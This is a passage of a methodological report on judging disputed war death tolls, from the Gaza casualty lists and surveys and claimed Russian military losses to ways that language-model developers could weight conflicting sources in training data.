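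Two of the three lists came from the ministry, and they may have been linked. The form was meant to supplement the hospital records, so families who knew that a hospital had registered a death had less reason to fill it in. That would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Families with no internet connection might neither use the form nor post an obituary, which would make the estimate too low. Jamaluddine and colleagues averaged several models that assumed different links between the lists. The plausible models' ranges together ran from 47,457 to 88,332. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, though even the lowest of these numbers is well above the ministry's count.

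DW reported that the study found no extra names in the ministry's records, but overlaps between lists can't show that there were none, because an invented name looks the same as a real death that the other lists missed.

Later records offer a partial check, as they did in Peru. By spring 2025 the ministry had named 41,976 people who died before the end of August 2024, up from 34,344 in its original list for that period. The study was right that many deaths were missing from the list. But the new number is more than 13,000 below the bottom of the study's range, even though it covers two more months. Either the estimate is too high or a great many of the dead were still unregistered. During the ceasefire of early 2025, workers recovered only 887 bodies, but they had little equipment for moving rubble, so that count doesn't show how many remained.

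### A survey that didn't use the ministry's records

A household survey doesn't rely on the ministry's lists. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), teams from a Palestinian polling organisation interviewed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. One adult in each household first listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each person and to any children born since. Making the list first was meant to discourage people from adding dead relatives who had lived elsewhere.

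The teams couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah because of the fighting, so they interviewed people who had fled from those places to tents and shelters in public buildings in the two accessible governorates. The researchers then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the pre-war population by age, sex, home governorate and household size.

The 9,729 people in the sample included 393 who had died violently. From these, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 per cent range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported about 49,090 for the same period, or 35 per cent fewer. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 per cent of the violent deaths in the survey and 54.0 per cent of the ministry's. These similar shares are the best evidence against the second charge, since the survey's records are separate from the ministry's.

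The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, about 7,700 of which would have been expected without a war. Even if the ministry had included all 16,300 in its toll, nearly 33,000 violent deaths would remain, so non-violent deaths could account for only part of the toll.

Some of the survey's limitations would make the estimate too low. The teams could not interview households with no survivors, and the researchers treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Spagat and colleagues also calculate that the estimate could rise by 7 to 27 per cent if death rates were higher among people who had stayed in areas the teams couldn't enter.

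They regard the three-list study's similar shortfall of about 40 per cent as a rare case of one method confirming another. The agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The two studies cover different periods, and the range of plausible three-list models was so wide that the survey's estimate could have been very different and still seemed to agree.

### The case against the survey

In June 2026 *The Lancet Global Health*, which had published the survey, printed a letter from Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent data analyst. They argue that the interviewers didn't follow the sampling plan. If they are right, the 2,000 households do not represent Gaza, and the published range is too narrow because it accounts only for random sampling error.

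Their strongest evidence concerns one team, Gaza9. Zlochin writes in The JC that it conducted about 8 per cent of the interviews but recorded roughly a quarter of the violent deaths. By these figures, about one in six people in its households had died violently, compared with one in 31 for all the other teams together. Its households averaged 3.7 people, and 28 per cent of their members were children. In Gaza as a whole, the average household has 5.5 people, and about half the population are children. A second team, Gaza3, recorded about twice the death rate of the rest. Its households were even smaller, averaging 2.8 people, and 19 per cent of their members were children.

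This combination is more worrying than a high death rate alone. A team sent to a heavily bombed area would find more deaths, but there is no obvious reason for it to find so few children. Both results could occur if the team recorded the dead carefully but left some of the living off the household list. Weighting can't correct that, because it only changes how much each recorded person counts.

Zlochin also describes a place where Gaza9 found deaths in 10 of 20 households while another team, a few buildings away, found none. He concludes that the results differ by team, not by location. Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* reports that, according to the interviewers' GPS traces, teams mostly visited homes along main roads, almost entirely omitted side streets, and sometimes surveyed the same area as another team. Zlochin calls the result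 a "convenience sample", made up of whoever was easiest to reach.

AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* lists further objections from the letter. The number of prisoners in the survey doesn't match independent detention figures, so other answers may be wrong too. Families who separated during the war might also have reported the same death twice.

### The survey team's reply

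Spagat and colleagues had already examined Gaza9 in their original paper and found that three of its sampling points were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and five were in heavily attacked areas. Interviews with a supervisor present gave similar results to those without one. In their published reply to the letter, which Zlochin quotes, they say the anomalies "were visible from early in the survey and actively discussed". They also suggest that the deaths reflect a "genuine spatial concentration of violence" and cite the weighting as a correction for the unusual households.

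The shelters are a good explanation for part of the difference. A building reserved for bereaved families could have many deaths while the one next door had none, so Zlochin's comparison of neighbouring teams is weaker evidence if it involved such a shelter. But the shelters don't explain Gaza3, or why Gaza9's households had so few children.

When DellaPergola first raised the point about double counting in 2025, Spagat replied that the chance of selecting both halves of a separated household, among roughly 400,000 households in Gaza, was tiny. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a household that has split in two has twice the chance of getting into the survey, even if the teams never find both halves. That makes no difference if bereaved households split as often as others, but if 20 per cent of them had split, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, the estimated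 death rate would be up to 9 per cent too high.

On prisoners, he replied that families might believe a dead relative was in prison, or might have reported people whom Israel had since released. The first mistake would make the survey's death toll too low.

The most useful test is to leave out the disputed interviews:

| Interviews used | Estimated violent deaths |
|---|---|
| All teams | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) |
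| Without Gaza9 | 64,100 (54,100–74,100) |
| Without Gaza9 and Gaza3, according to Zlochin | More than a fifth below 75,200, so under about 60,200 |
| The ministry's count | 49,090 |

Zlochin says that the ministry's figure falls within the survey's margin of error if both teams are excluded. The claim that the ministry missed 35 per cent of violent deaths is therefore much less secure than the published range implies. But his objection only weakens the evidence for an undercount and gives no evidence of an overcount. The survey could show that the ministry had inflated its total only if the remaining teams had also exaggerated deaths, by enough to outweigh the deaths in families with no survivors and among the missing.

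### Fighters and civilians

The third charge is correct. The ministry doesn't record whether a dead person was a fighter, and it holds Israel responsible for every death on the list. Its total is therefore not a count of civilians, and its records can't support a claim that it is.

Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff of Israel's army, said in January 2025 that it had killed nearly 20,000 militants in Gaza. US intelligence put the number at 10,000 to 15,000. These are claimed totals, and Epstein considers the army's figure plausible but so far unsupported. The army holds captured personnel files and its own combat reports, but outsiders can't examine them.

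We can at least check whether the army's figure is compatible with the number of dead men. The table assumes that all 20,000 militants were men in the age groups shown and that each source included them in its count.

| Source | Men killed | Women killed | Men left after subtracting 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's list of March 2025, ages 18–59 | 22,265 | 8,304 | 2,265 |
| Household survey, ages 18–64 | 32,900 | 16,600 | 12,900 |

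The first row is hard to believe because it implies that nearly four times as many women as civilian men died. So either the army's figure is too high or thousands of dead fighters are missing from the ministry's list. Epstein thinks many are missing, because fighters die in tunnels and remote places and Hamas presses families not to acknowledge them. The second row implies a more plausible number of civilian men. The army's claim about militants therefore fits the survey's higher death toll, which supporters of Israel have attacked, better than it fits the ministry's lower one. If some of the fighters were boys, the implied number of civilian men killed would be slightly higher, but neither source shows which of the dead men were fighting.

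### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions of the list | Which entries the ministry added, corrected or removed | Whether the remaining entries are true |
| Test the identity numbers | Which numbers are mistyped or temporary | Whether the owner of a valid number is dead |
| Look up names in the population registry | Whether the person existed, and their age and sex | Whether a missing person is dead, or what killed them |
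| Examine the daily totals | Whether they vary less than they should, if the normal variation is known | Whether the names are real |
| Estimate from overlapping lists | Roughly how many deaths the lists missed, under a stated assumption | Whether any of the recorded deaths are invented |
| Survey households | Whether the total and the age and sex shares are badly wrong | Which entries are false, or the exact total |

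The newest version of the list that outsiders have analysed is the thirteenth, which the ministry gave to the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. Epstein reported on X that it runs to 10 November 2025 and has 68,820 entries with duplicates removed (GabrielEpsteinX, 2026). According to Common Dreams, an analyst found that 99.91 per cent of the entries were complete, with verified identity numbers. He also found that the ministry had removed 64 deaths from earlier lists and restored 158 names it had removed by March 2025.

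Early in 2026, Israeli media reported that an army officer had accepted the ministry's figures, but the army distanced itself from the report. Official acceptance would have been an admission against interest, and stronger evidence than any of the statistical arguments about the total. The officer's reported remark is weaker evidence because the army disowned it, and it covered only the number of deaths, not how many of the dead were civilians.

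By early December 2026 the official toll had reached 74,812, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026). The survey's estimate is almost the same, at 75,200, but it covers only the first 15 months of the war, while the official toll covers more than three years. If the survey is right, the official count is still thousands of deaths short.

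## Compare claimed totals when there are no names

Most governments at war publish only a total number of deaths, unlike Gaza's Health Ministry, which also publishes names. On 21 September 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. In the same week Ukraine's defence ministry put the figure at 55,510. Neither figure came with names, so analysts had no records to match. Most of the casualty claims that language models process are also totals without names.

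An analyst can still collect many such claims and estimate how high or low each source's totals tend to be relative to the others, but this comparison alone is not enough to find the true number.

### Estimate a bias for each source and each side

Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, tried this for the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They collected 4,609 claims about deaths, injuries and destroyed equipment and sorted them by who originally made them, so a Pentagon figure reported on CNN counted as American. Ukrainian sources made 3,858 claims, Russian sources 247 and open-source investigators 169. The rest came from the United Nations, the United States, Britain and others.

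Leaving out random error and a correction for claims given as ranges, the model is:

log(claimed losses) = log(true losses) + bias

Because of the logarithms, a bias works as a multiplier. A source that always doubles the toll has the same bias whether 50 people died or 5,000. Each group of sources has a separate bias for each side's losses and for each type of loss, so Russian sources have one bias for Russian deaths, another for Ukrainian deaths and another for Ukrainian tanks.

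The model estimates some of these biases from very few claims. Only 67 claims from all sources concerned Ukrainian military deaths, compared with 523 for Russian ones. The model therefore also uses a source's other claims about the same side. If Russian sources overstate Ukrainian tank losses, the model raises its estimate of how much they overstate Ukrainian deaths. That is reasonable when data are scarce, but a ministry may be more careful about tanks, which anyone can count in photographs, than about dead soldiers.

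The model also needs a starting assumption about how biased the sources are. Radford and colleagues centred every bias on zero, so the model treats a source as unbiased unless the claims suggest otherwise. On that basis they estimated that 76,687 Russian soldiers had died by 23 February 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 38,670 to 139,772. For Ukraine they estimated 17,223 deaths, with a range of 6,219 to 39,105.

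The next table shows how many deaths each side reported for every death in the model's estimate.

| Who made the claim | Russian soldiers killed | Ukrainian soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian sources | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 4.3 |
| Ukrainian sources | Nearly 2 (1.0–3.4) | No clear bias |

Each side appears to have exaggerated the other's deaths, and Russia appears to have understated its own. The result for Ukraine's reports of its own dead is the weakest of the four. When there are few claims, a model that starts by assuming no bias will tend to estimate no bias as well.

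### Why the claims can't fix the scale

Suppose one source says that 800 people died in an attack and another says 200. Many pairs of biases would explain these claims, including the following:

| True deaths | First source multiplies by | Second source multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1 |
| 400 | 2 | ½ |
| 800 | 1 | ¼ |

Every row reproduces both claims exactly. More attacks would not help us choose between them, which we can prove in two lines. For any source and any attack, the model is:

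log(claim) = log(truth) + bias

Now add the same number, c, to the log of every true toll and subtract it from every source's bias:

(log(truth) + c) + (bias − c) = log(truth) + bias

The predicted claims don't change, so the model fits the data equally well for any value of c. If c is log 2, for instance, every death toll doubles and every source's multiplier halves.

Claims do contain information about ratios. If the two sources report 1,600 and 400 deaths the following month, we can infer that deaths doubled, provided that neither source changed how it reports them. We also know that the first source's figures are four times the second's. But claims don't determine every ratio. In the model of Radford and colleagues, a source can have one bias for Russian losses and another for Ukrainian losses, so each side's toll has its own unknown scale. Their estimate that Russia lost 5.5 soldiers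 for every Ukrainian soldier lost, with a range of 1.6 to 14.5, therefore depends on the starting assumption too.

In the example of 800 and 200, assuming that both biases are probably close to zero would give an estimate of 400. This is the geometric mean (the square root of 800 × 200), another way of splitting the difference. If a third source also claims 800, the estimate rises to 504, even if that source is an ally of the first with no information of its own. For the two ministries' claims of September 2022, the geometric mean is about 18,150, while the full model, which draws on more sources and dates, gives 31,532.

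To fix the scale, we need evidence from outside the claims, such as a toll that investigators have established for one attack. If exhumations show that 250 people died in the first attack, the first source multiplied the toll by 3.2 and the second by 0.8. We can then correct their claims about other attacks, as long as their biases stay the same.

### Check the scale against registered deaths

Russia's own population statistics can be used to check claims about how many Russians have died in the war in Ukraine. The war has killed mostly young men, whereas Covid-19 killed women as well. Kobak, Bessudnov and colleagues used this difference to separate war deaths from pandemic deaths in *War fatalities in Russia in 2022–2023 estimated via excess male mortality* (2024). Kobak had earlier helped the exiled Russian news outlets Meduza and Mediazona make a similar estimate for 2022. Meduza's *Double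 the dead* (2024) extended that earlier estimate to the end of 2023 and put the total at 64,000 or more.

The model's estimate of 76,687 for the first twelve months is higher than the figure of 64,000 for almost two years. Meduza also found that excess male deaths nearly doubled from 2022 to 2023. Splitting the 64,000 in that proportion gives about 28,000 soldiers dead by 23 February 2023, which is below the bottom of the model's range.

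The comparison is rough, because the statistics leave out unregistered deaths and may leave out fighters from occupied parts of Ukraine. But late registrations of deaths from 2022 and 2023 are now rare, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026). The model's figure was therefore probably much too high.

With a lower scale, we would still conclude that Russia understated its losses and Ukraine overstated them, but our estimate of each distortion would also change. The model's estimate for February 2023 is about 2.7 times the figure of 28,000. Dividing its estimate for September 2022 by the same factor gives about 11,500 deaths. Shoigu's figure would then have been about half the true number instead of a fifth, and the Ukrainian ministry's nearly five times the true number instead of less than twice.

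Named counts give a minimum death toll. Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and a team of volunteers collect names from relatives' posts, local media and regional officials. They had found 12,225 by January 2023, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Journalists identify at least 12,200 names of Russian service members killed* (2023), and 292,000 by early December 2026, according to Mediazona (2026). Readers can now check a random sample of 384 entries. A public random number selects the sample each day, so the compilers can't choose it in advance. If a checker found no false entries in one sample, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the whole list was false.

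The growth of such a list is a poor guide to the pace of the fighting, because names appear when somebody finds and publishes them, which may be years after the death. *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (Basmat, 2026) reports that the compilers added 3,393 names in the second half of August 2026. By Mediazona's count, they added about 33,000 in the next six weeks.

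The best reference point so far is a set of millions of death records from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, which hackers gave to journalists in November 2026. The records have no names, but each describes one death. The state kept them for its own use, so it had less reason to shape them for an audience. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes checking the records against the named list, the inheritance register and court rulings. Shukiurov (2026), in *Rosstat leaks*, found that total deaths from all causes in the records closely matched Rosstat's published figures for 2023 and 2024.

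Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares the results several outlets got from these records. The table sets those results beside the other figures a search might return.

| Russian military deaths | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 5,937 | The defence minister's total for September 2022 |
| 292,000 | Names found in public sources by early December 2026 |
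| 474,000–499,000 | Registered deaths that outlets classified as military, to August or September 2026 |
| 611,000 to more than 720,000 | Registered deaths plus an estimate of those not yet registered |

The outlets' counts of registered deaths agree closely, but they all used the same leak, so the agreement shows only that they classified the records in similar ways. The estimates in the last row differ more because each outlet had to choose a model of delays in registering deaths. The lowest estimate also leaves out everyone a court had declared dead. Totals also depend on who is counted. The hackers' own first tally, of more than 450,000, included civilians killed in airstrikes and in Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, according to The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026).

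Later claims also cast doubt on the assumption that a source's bias stays the same. In December 2024 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, put Russian deaths at 198,000. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025) gave an outside figure two months later, and the gap between the two figures is much smaller than the one in 2022. Ukraine's claims may have become more accurate, or the president and the ministry may count differently. The model of Radford and colleagues can't represent either possibility, because it gives all Ukrainian sources a single bias for Russian deaths over the whole period.

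### Weight each source by its accuracy

Computer scientists have another way to resolve conflicting claims, called truth discovery. A program first guesses which claims are true, usually by a vote among the sources. It scores each source by how often its claims match those guesses, then takes the vote again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores. It repeats the scoring and voting until the answers stop changing.

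Here is a small case with invented death tolls from three sources:

| Attack | Source A | Source B | Source C | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 25 | Tie |

The first vote decided three attacks. A agreed with the result on all three, B on two and C on one, so their weights become 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The first vote could not settle the fourth attack, but in the second vote A's higher weight makes its figure of 15 the answer. The other answers stay the same. Updating the weights again changes nothing, so the program stops.

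The same procedure can fail badly when most of the sources are biased in the same direction. Suppose A is a careful investigator who is always right, while B, an army spokesman, and C, a state news agency, both report half the true number.

| Attack | Investigator | Army | State agency | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The program now gives the investigator a weight of 0 and the other two a weight of 1. If only the investigator and the army report on a fourth attack, a simple vote would be tied, but truth discovery would select the army's figure. The weights would be the same after three hundred attacks of this kind as after three. Copy detection might help if the agency reprints the army's figures, but not if the agency and the army each halve the toll for their own reasons.

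Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, tested 12 methods on artificial data with 50 sources and 1,000 facts. When 80 per cent of the sources always told the truth, nearly all the methods were almost always right. When 80 per cent always gave false values and only a few values competed for each fact, most methods did worse than random guessing, and between 10 and 40 per cent of the values they accepted were true. They did better with more possible values, because the false claims were then split among more of them. Disputes about who fired a missile often have only two possible answers, so they resemble the harder test.

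One established fact can make the program trust the investigator in the example. If exhumations show that 12 people died in the first attack and the program sets its initial weights from that, the investigator starts with a weight of 1, the others start with 0, and every answer changes. Li and colleagues describe other methods that set the initial weights from a trusted outside source. Most methods give each source a single accuracy score, although some score it separately on each subject.

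Accuracy weighting wastes information even with the right anchor. It gives the army and the state agency no weight because their figures are never right, but anyone who knows that they halve every toll can recover the true toll by doubling their figures. A bias model is better suited to numbers because it can make this kind of correction.

A single accuracy score also doesn't distinguish leaving things out from making them up. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with the cast of a film. One website lists only one of three actors. Another lists two of the three, plus a man who was not in the film. Across all four names, both sites are right half the time, but only the first can be trusted when it names someone. The paper's method estimates the two error rates separately. For attacks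 on civilians, it could show that an army reports few of the killings it commits but invents almost none. The method infers those rates from the sources' claims, so it would need some established facts when most sources share a bias.

### Keep the low, best and high figures

Coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program use their judgement to record a low, a best and a high estimate of the deaths in each event. When reports conflict, they use the number from the source they judge most reliable as the best estimate, and the other credible claims set the low and high estimates. If they can't tell which source is more reliable, they generally use the lower number as the best estimate. The high estimate can also include deaths when the coders are unsure which parties were involved.

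Suppose an army says that its attack on a village killed 5 civilians, and the insurgents say 60. What the coders record depends on whether they have a better source:

| Evidence | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter reached the village and counted 25 dead | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Only the two parties' claims, with no reason to prefer either | 5 | 5 | 60 |

The rule for the second row makes it hard to inflate the data with unsupported claims. But it favours the party that claims fewer deaths, which is often the one accused of causing them. Over a hundred such attacks, the best estimates would add up to 500 and the high estimates to 6,000. A reader who saw only the 500 would probably mistake the army's own total for a neutral estimate.

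The coders do not calculate how likely the true toll is to fall between the low and high figures, so the two figures are not a 95 per cent range. If mistakes in different events are unrelated, they will partly cancel out when the figures are added up, and the true total is unlikely to be near either the sum of the low figures or the sum of the high ones. The mistakes won't cancel out if one army supplied all the low figures and always understated the toll.

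Reporting only the best estimate removes the evidence of a dispute. A best estimate of 25 looks the same whether the reports ranged from 24 to 26 or from 5 to 60. A language model trained only on best estimates cannot distinguish tolls the parties accept from those they contest.

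## Build training data from disputed records

Casualty statisticians work with lists of the dead. Language model developers have a few such lists, but most of their training data is ordinary text, in which a death toll may appear once or a hundred thousand times. The casualty methods can help with both kinds of data, though text from the web often fails to meet the methods' requirements.

### Which methods carry over

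| Method | Works on a database of deaths or events? | Works on web text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe each source | Yes | Partly | People can research the organisations that first issued the claims, but not the millions of sites that repeat them |
| Match records | Yes | Partly | Software can match a passage to an event if it gives a place and a date, but a total for a whole war matches nobody in particular |
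| Find copies | Yes, with difficulty | Mostly | Copied sentences are easier to recognise than copied names, though translation and rewriting hide them |
| Stratify | Yes | As a check only | Counting pages by language, period or alleged perpetrator exposes gaps but doesn't fill them |
| Estimate what is missing | Yes, if several lists overlap | No | Web pages are not lists of countable things, and much of their overlap comes from copying |
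| Vary the assumptions | Yes | Yes, at a price | Each new assumption about the sources means training another model |

Tracing a claim to its origin saves the most work, because one good description then covers every page that repeats the claim. Matching could reduce the kind of confusion between airstrikes that GPT-3.5 showed, if developers added the event's place and date to each passage that gives a toll.

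Stratifying a collection can reveal an imbalance that doesn't show in the overall count. A collection might have equal numbers of pages from two sides of a war, but its Turkish pages might all give one side's account.

A developer can vary the assumptions by training several small models on the same text with different weights for the sources, then asking them all the same questions. If the answers differ, they depend on how the sources were weighted. A company can afford this. In *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), training a model with 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) took about three days on four processors, and training one twice that size took five days. But small models are an imperfect guide, because some effects of training appear only in larger ones.

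### Why multiple systems estimation needs a database

Multiple systems estimation (MSE) works when we can count the items, match them across lists, and know where the lists came from. A database of attacks can meet these conditions. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 500 attacks that coders found in newspapers, and a human rights group has separately recorded 300 attacks in the same war.

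| Attacks by | In the database | On the group's list | On both | Estimated total | Share in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army | 400 | 200 | 160 | 500 | 80% |
| The insurgents | 100 | 100 | 40 | 250 | 40% |

If the two lists are independent, the database includes most of the army's attacks but fewer than half of the insurgents'. A model trained on it would learn that the army carried out 80 per cent of the attacks, although the army's estimated share is 67 per cent. The developer can look for more records of insurgent attacks, or at least state in the training text that many are missing.

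A web corpus (a very large collection of web pages) has no similar unit to count. One page may describe a single death, another ten thousand and another none. Counting statements instead of pages doesn't help, because a statement like "3,117 dead" doesn't identify a person we could match across pages. There are also no separate lists to compare. Even the Arabic web and the English web aren't separate, because news organisations translate one another's stories, so the overlap would partly measure translation. And "everything that happened in the war" has no fixed number of items to estimate.

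Manrique-Vallier and colleagues suggest that repeated entries for one person on a single list contain useful information, because a death that several witnesses reported was probably easier to learn about. This reasoning doesn't apply to copied web pages, because nine hundred copies of a press release show how widely it spread but not how many people saw the deaths.

Giving some text more weight can't restore what nobody recorded. In the invented war near the start of this report, the pooled lists named 840 of the army's 1,000 victims and 190 of the insurgents' 1,000. A developer who somehow knew the true totals could repeat each record of a killing by insurgents 4.4 times, so that both sides' killings appeared equally often. The model would see those 190 deaths more often but still learn nothing about the other 810. If most of the 190 died in one town, it would also learn that the insurgents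 killed mainly there.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models on news from three continents and left out the fourth. The models were worse at predicting news from the missing continent, even when every training article was labeled with its web address, country and continent.

### One thousand pages about one death toll

Suppose that 1,000 web pages give a death toll for another invented war. Of these, 900 repeat a health ministry's press release, which gives a toll of 10,000. Another 80 repeat a statement by the army accused of the killings, which gives a toll of 2,000. The last 20 report a household survey by researchers from neither side, who estimate 14,000 deaths. The table shows how much each figure would influence a model under three ways of weighting the pages.

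| Weighting | Ministry: 10,000 | Army: 2,000 | Survey: 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By page | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| By origin | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| By evidence (one person's judgement) | 35% | 5% | 60% |

If the developer does nothing, the training data is weighted by page, which favours whoever is copied most. If the army paid 1,000 websites to carry its statement, its share would rise from 8 to 54 per cent without any new evidence. Developers already remove many near-identical pages, as Fan, Hashemi and colleagues note in *Beyond URLs* (2025), but their software may keep a page on which a journalist has rewritten a press release.

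Weighting by origin gives the ministry, the army and the survey one share each, however many pages repeat them, so paying for copies achieves nothing. But the army's unsupported statement now has four times its previous influence, and as much as the survey. If the defence minister and the prime minister also issue separate statements, the army's side has three of the five origins, or 60 per cent of the weight. The developer therefore has to group origins by where their information came from, not just by who signed the statement.

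The opposite mistake is to treat independent confirmation as copying. Perhaps 30 of the 900 pages are by reporters who quoted the ministry's total and then counted bodies at two hospitals themselves. Those counts are new evidence, and they are lost if software attributes all 900 pages to the ministry.

Weighting by evidence tries to correct for both problems. The invented weights in the last row reflect the judgement that the survey used a known method, the ministry has published names for many of its dead, and the army has published nothing. Another careful person might choose quite different weights. The weights also depend on the question. The ministry's list is better than the survey for finding out whether a particular man died, and neither may be much use for finding out who killed him. If it later emerged that some of the survey's interviewers had broken the rules, as critics of the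 Gaza survey allege, the developer would have to choose new weights and train again.

Giving the survey 60 per cent of the influence and the ministry 35 per cent also means counting each survey page 77 times as much as each ministry page. The model may then memorise the 20 survey pages word for word. The developer could instead discard most of the ministry pages, but some of them probably contain names or local details that appear nowhere else.

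Weighting by origin seems the best default of the three, because it doesn't give a number extra weight for being copied and requires fewer judgements than weighting by evidence. But all three methods only change how often each number appears in the training data, and a user needs to know that there are three numbers and where each came from. Depending on how its output is sampled, a model trained on the last row might give "14,000" every time, or "2,000" one time in twenty, with no sign that the number is disputed.

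### How a model could learn which source to trust

A model might also learn during training which sources are more reliable, and then give more weight to their new statements. Two early experiments showed that this can happen.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings of letters, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training sentences identified the person a string stood for, and each began with one of two tags, which acted as the sources. The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them beforehand.

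In the first stage, the model also saw questions and answers about the people the strings stood for. The answers always fitted the sentences with the first tag and never fitted those with the second. If a sentence with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, for example, the answers described a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only new sentences about new strings, all of them true, some with each tag. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered better if the sentence had carried the tag that was reliable in the first stage. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions. Across models of different sizes, it became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

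The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When half the sentences under each tag were true, the tags made no difference. When 95 per cent of the sentences under the first tag and 5 per cent under the second were true, the model absorbed the first tag's few false sentences more than the second tag's few true ones. Giving an interested party a single reliability score creates the same problem. A model that learned to rely on an army's accurate dates and places would also accept its false count of the civilians it killed. It would also disregard an admission against interest from a party that usually lies.

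A more direct test asked the model whom a string stood for. The model did even better on sentences with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on sources that disagreed. They invented 60 chatbots and two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. For the other 20, it included only the two conflicting reports, and the researchers then asked the model what these chatbots did.

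| How often the unattributed text agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which outlet to follow, but followed it more often than its record justified. When an outlet had been right three times in four, the model followed it in 92 per cent of new disputes. Always choosing the better outlet is sensible for someone who must give a single answer, but it hides the one case in four where the other outlet is right. The model also only had to repeat a description in this test. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make it behave as the more reliable source described, the results were inconclusive.

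In both experiments, the model treated a source as more reliable when it agreed with the rest of the training text, which the researchers had written to be correct. In a real war, the rest of the text may be 900 copies of one press release. The ministry would then seem very reliable, and the survey unreliable, because the ministry agrees with nearly everything else. As with truth discovery programs, the remedy is to include some established facts, in this case tolls that exhumations or courts have confirmed, next to what each party claimed at the time. Keeping a separate reliability record for each kind of fact would help with the army that lies only about civilians, though neither experiment tested that.

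Models also seem to give little weight to a source's apparent standing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that trained models on artificial documents asserting a false fact. Changing the people and institutions who made the claim had little effect on how firmly the models treated it as true. Consistency between the documents mattered much more, as did stating the false fact directly and often. This doesn't necessarily contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because their tags had a track record that the model could learn from, while the sources in the later experiments had only a respectable name or style. But a developer can't expect a model to discount a partisan claim just because the page shows who made it.

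### Put source labels in the training text

Training text usually comes with no reliable indication of its source. Developers can add one, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave a short code to each of 100,000 documents about invented people. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the documents, then taught it to answer questions and cite the code of the document that supported the answer. A single code at the start or end of a document worked badly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to each fact. The model did much better with the code after every sentence. On documents it had not practised citing, its first citation was then correct for 47 per cent of its correct answers. But repeating the code increased the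 amount of text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English.

The main limitation for disputed records is that each fact appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between two sources or recognise that one had copied the other. If a model learned a ministry's death toll from 900 pages that repeated it, citing one of those pages would not tell the user that the figure came from the ministry.

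In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on real web pages. They put the website's name before each page for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on standard tests as one trained without labels on 50 per cent more text. Labels also gave users some control. One score on common-sense questions was 7.3 percentage points higher when the questions followed the name of a trivia site than when they followed the name of the anonymous forum 4chan.

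Replacing each website's name with a meaningless code worked equally well, because the model only needed a label showing which pages came from the same site. So a developer can label sources without first deciding which to trust.

The labels have to be specific. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that labeling text with its full web address let a model reach with 60 billion tokens (pieces of words) the performance that normally took 100 billion. A detailed quality score worked about as well, but a score with only three levels had no noticeable effect when placed before the text. This suggests that labeling sources "reliable" or "unreliable" would achieve little, though the tests measured general knowledge, not how models handle disputes.

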